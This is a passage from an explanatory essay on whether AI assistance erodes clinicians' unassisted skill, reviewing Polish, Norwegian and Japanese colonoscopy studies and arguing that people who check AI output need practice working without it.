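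| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the software and 22.4% without it. Their rate without the software had fallen by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the whole fall, those 6 points are skill loss, and the doctors' dependence on the software afterwards was the 2.9-point difference between their rates with and without it. A hospital that compared only those two rates would think the software had helped, even though the doctors had found adenomas in a larger share of patients before it arrived. However, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance.

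Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. They suggest that some of that gain may have come from doctors in the control groups doing worse than usual because they had also been using AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

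The Polish study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, and still found a fall in detection. Zhou thinks there were probably other differences that they didn't adjust for. She also notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

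The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), so the fall seems to have been in less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas were rare, though, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

It's also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest another possibility, "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the software to find growths may put less effort into watching for them and more into other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. In their reply, the Polish study's researchers describe their own work as hypothesis-generating.

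### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

If the doctors in Poland were only paying less attention, their detection rate might recover once they stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after giving it up. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Such growths are easier to record than adenomas, which require a laboratory test to identify.

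| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in Norway had stopped.

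The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' results hardly differed between their first and last phases. But about 17 months passed between those phases on average, and the doctors might have improved in that time without AI. They may have lost no skill, or AI may have held back their improvement. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI could separate these explanations.

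*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese hospital study of 4,712 patients, found that detection without AI didn't decline over three years. The doctors worked in rooms with and without the software throughout, so, as the researchers acknowledge in *Reply to Henry and East*, the software's direct effect is difficult to separate from skills that doctors carried over from using it.

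A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that AI had reduced doctors' unassisted performance. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the effect. The studies give hospitals a reason to monitor unassisted detection, but they don't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

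Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it. Carry-over could distort these trials too, because if doctors take months to recover from using AI, those who use it first will do worse in their period without it. To avoid this, researchers could leave a long gap between the periods or compare the groups using only the first period.

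### Why people who check AI need to work without it

When the software misses a growth, no mark appears on the screen. The doctor has to find the growth just as she would without AI, so the patient depends on her unassisted skill.

Suppose the software marks 90 out of 100 growths, and the doctor finds 60% of the ones it misses. Together they find 96. If her unassisted skill declines and she finds only 40% of the missed ones, they find 94. The assisted score has fallen by 2 points, but the number of growths that nobody finds has risen from 4 to 6, an increase of half. A hospital that tracked only the assisted score could easily overlook the decline in her skill.

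For programmers, the ability to check work depends less on the ability to do it, because someone may be able to recognise bad code without being able to write better code herself. But checking still takes experience. A security engineer told Anthropic that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Other employees worried about losing the skills they need to both write and criticise code. Those worries aren't measurements, but in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between programmers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding faults.

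Checkers are therefore in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, even if they use AI every day. They need to avoid accepting wrong answers now and get enough practice to notice them later. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with the software off. If the software helps doctors find more growths, switching it off during real examinations would disadvantage some patients. Hospitals could avoid that by using simulations for some of the practice.
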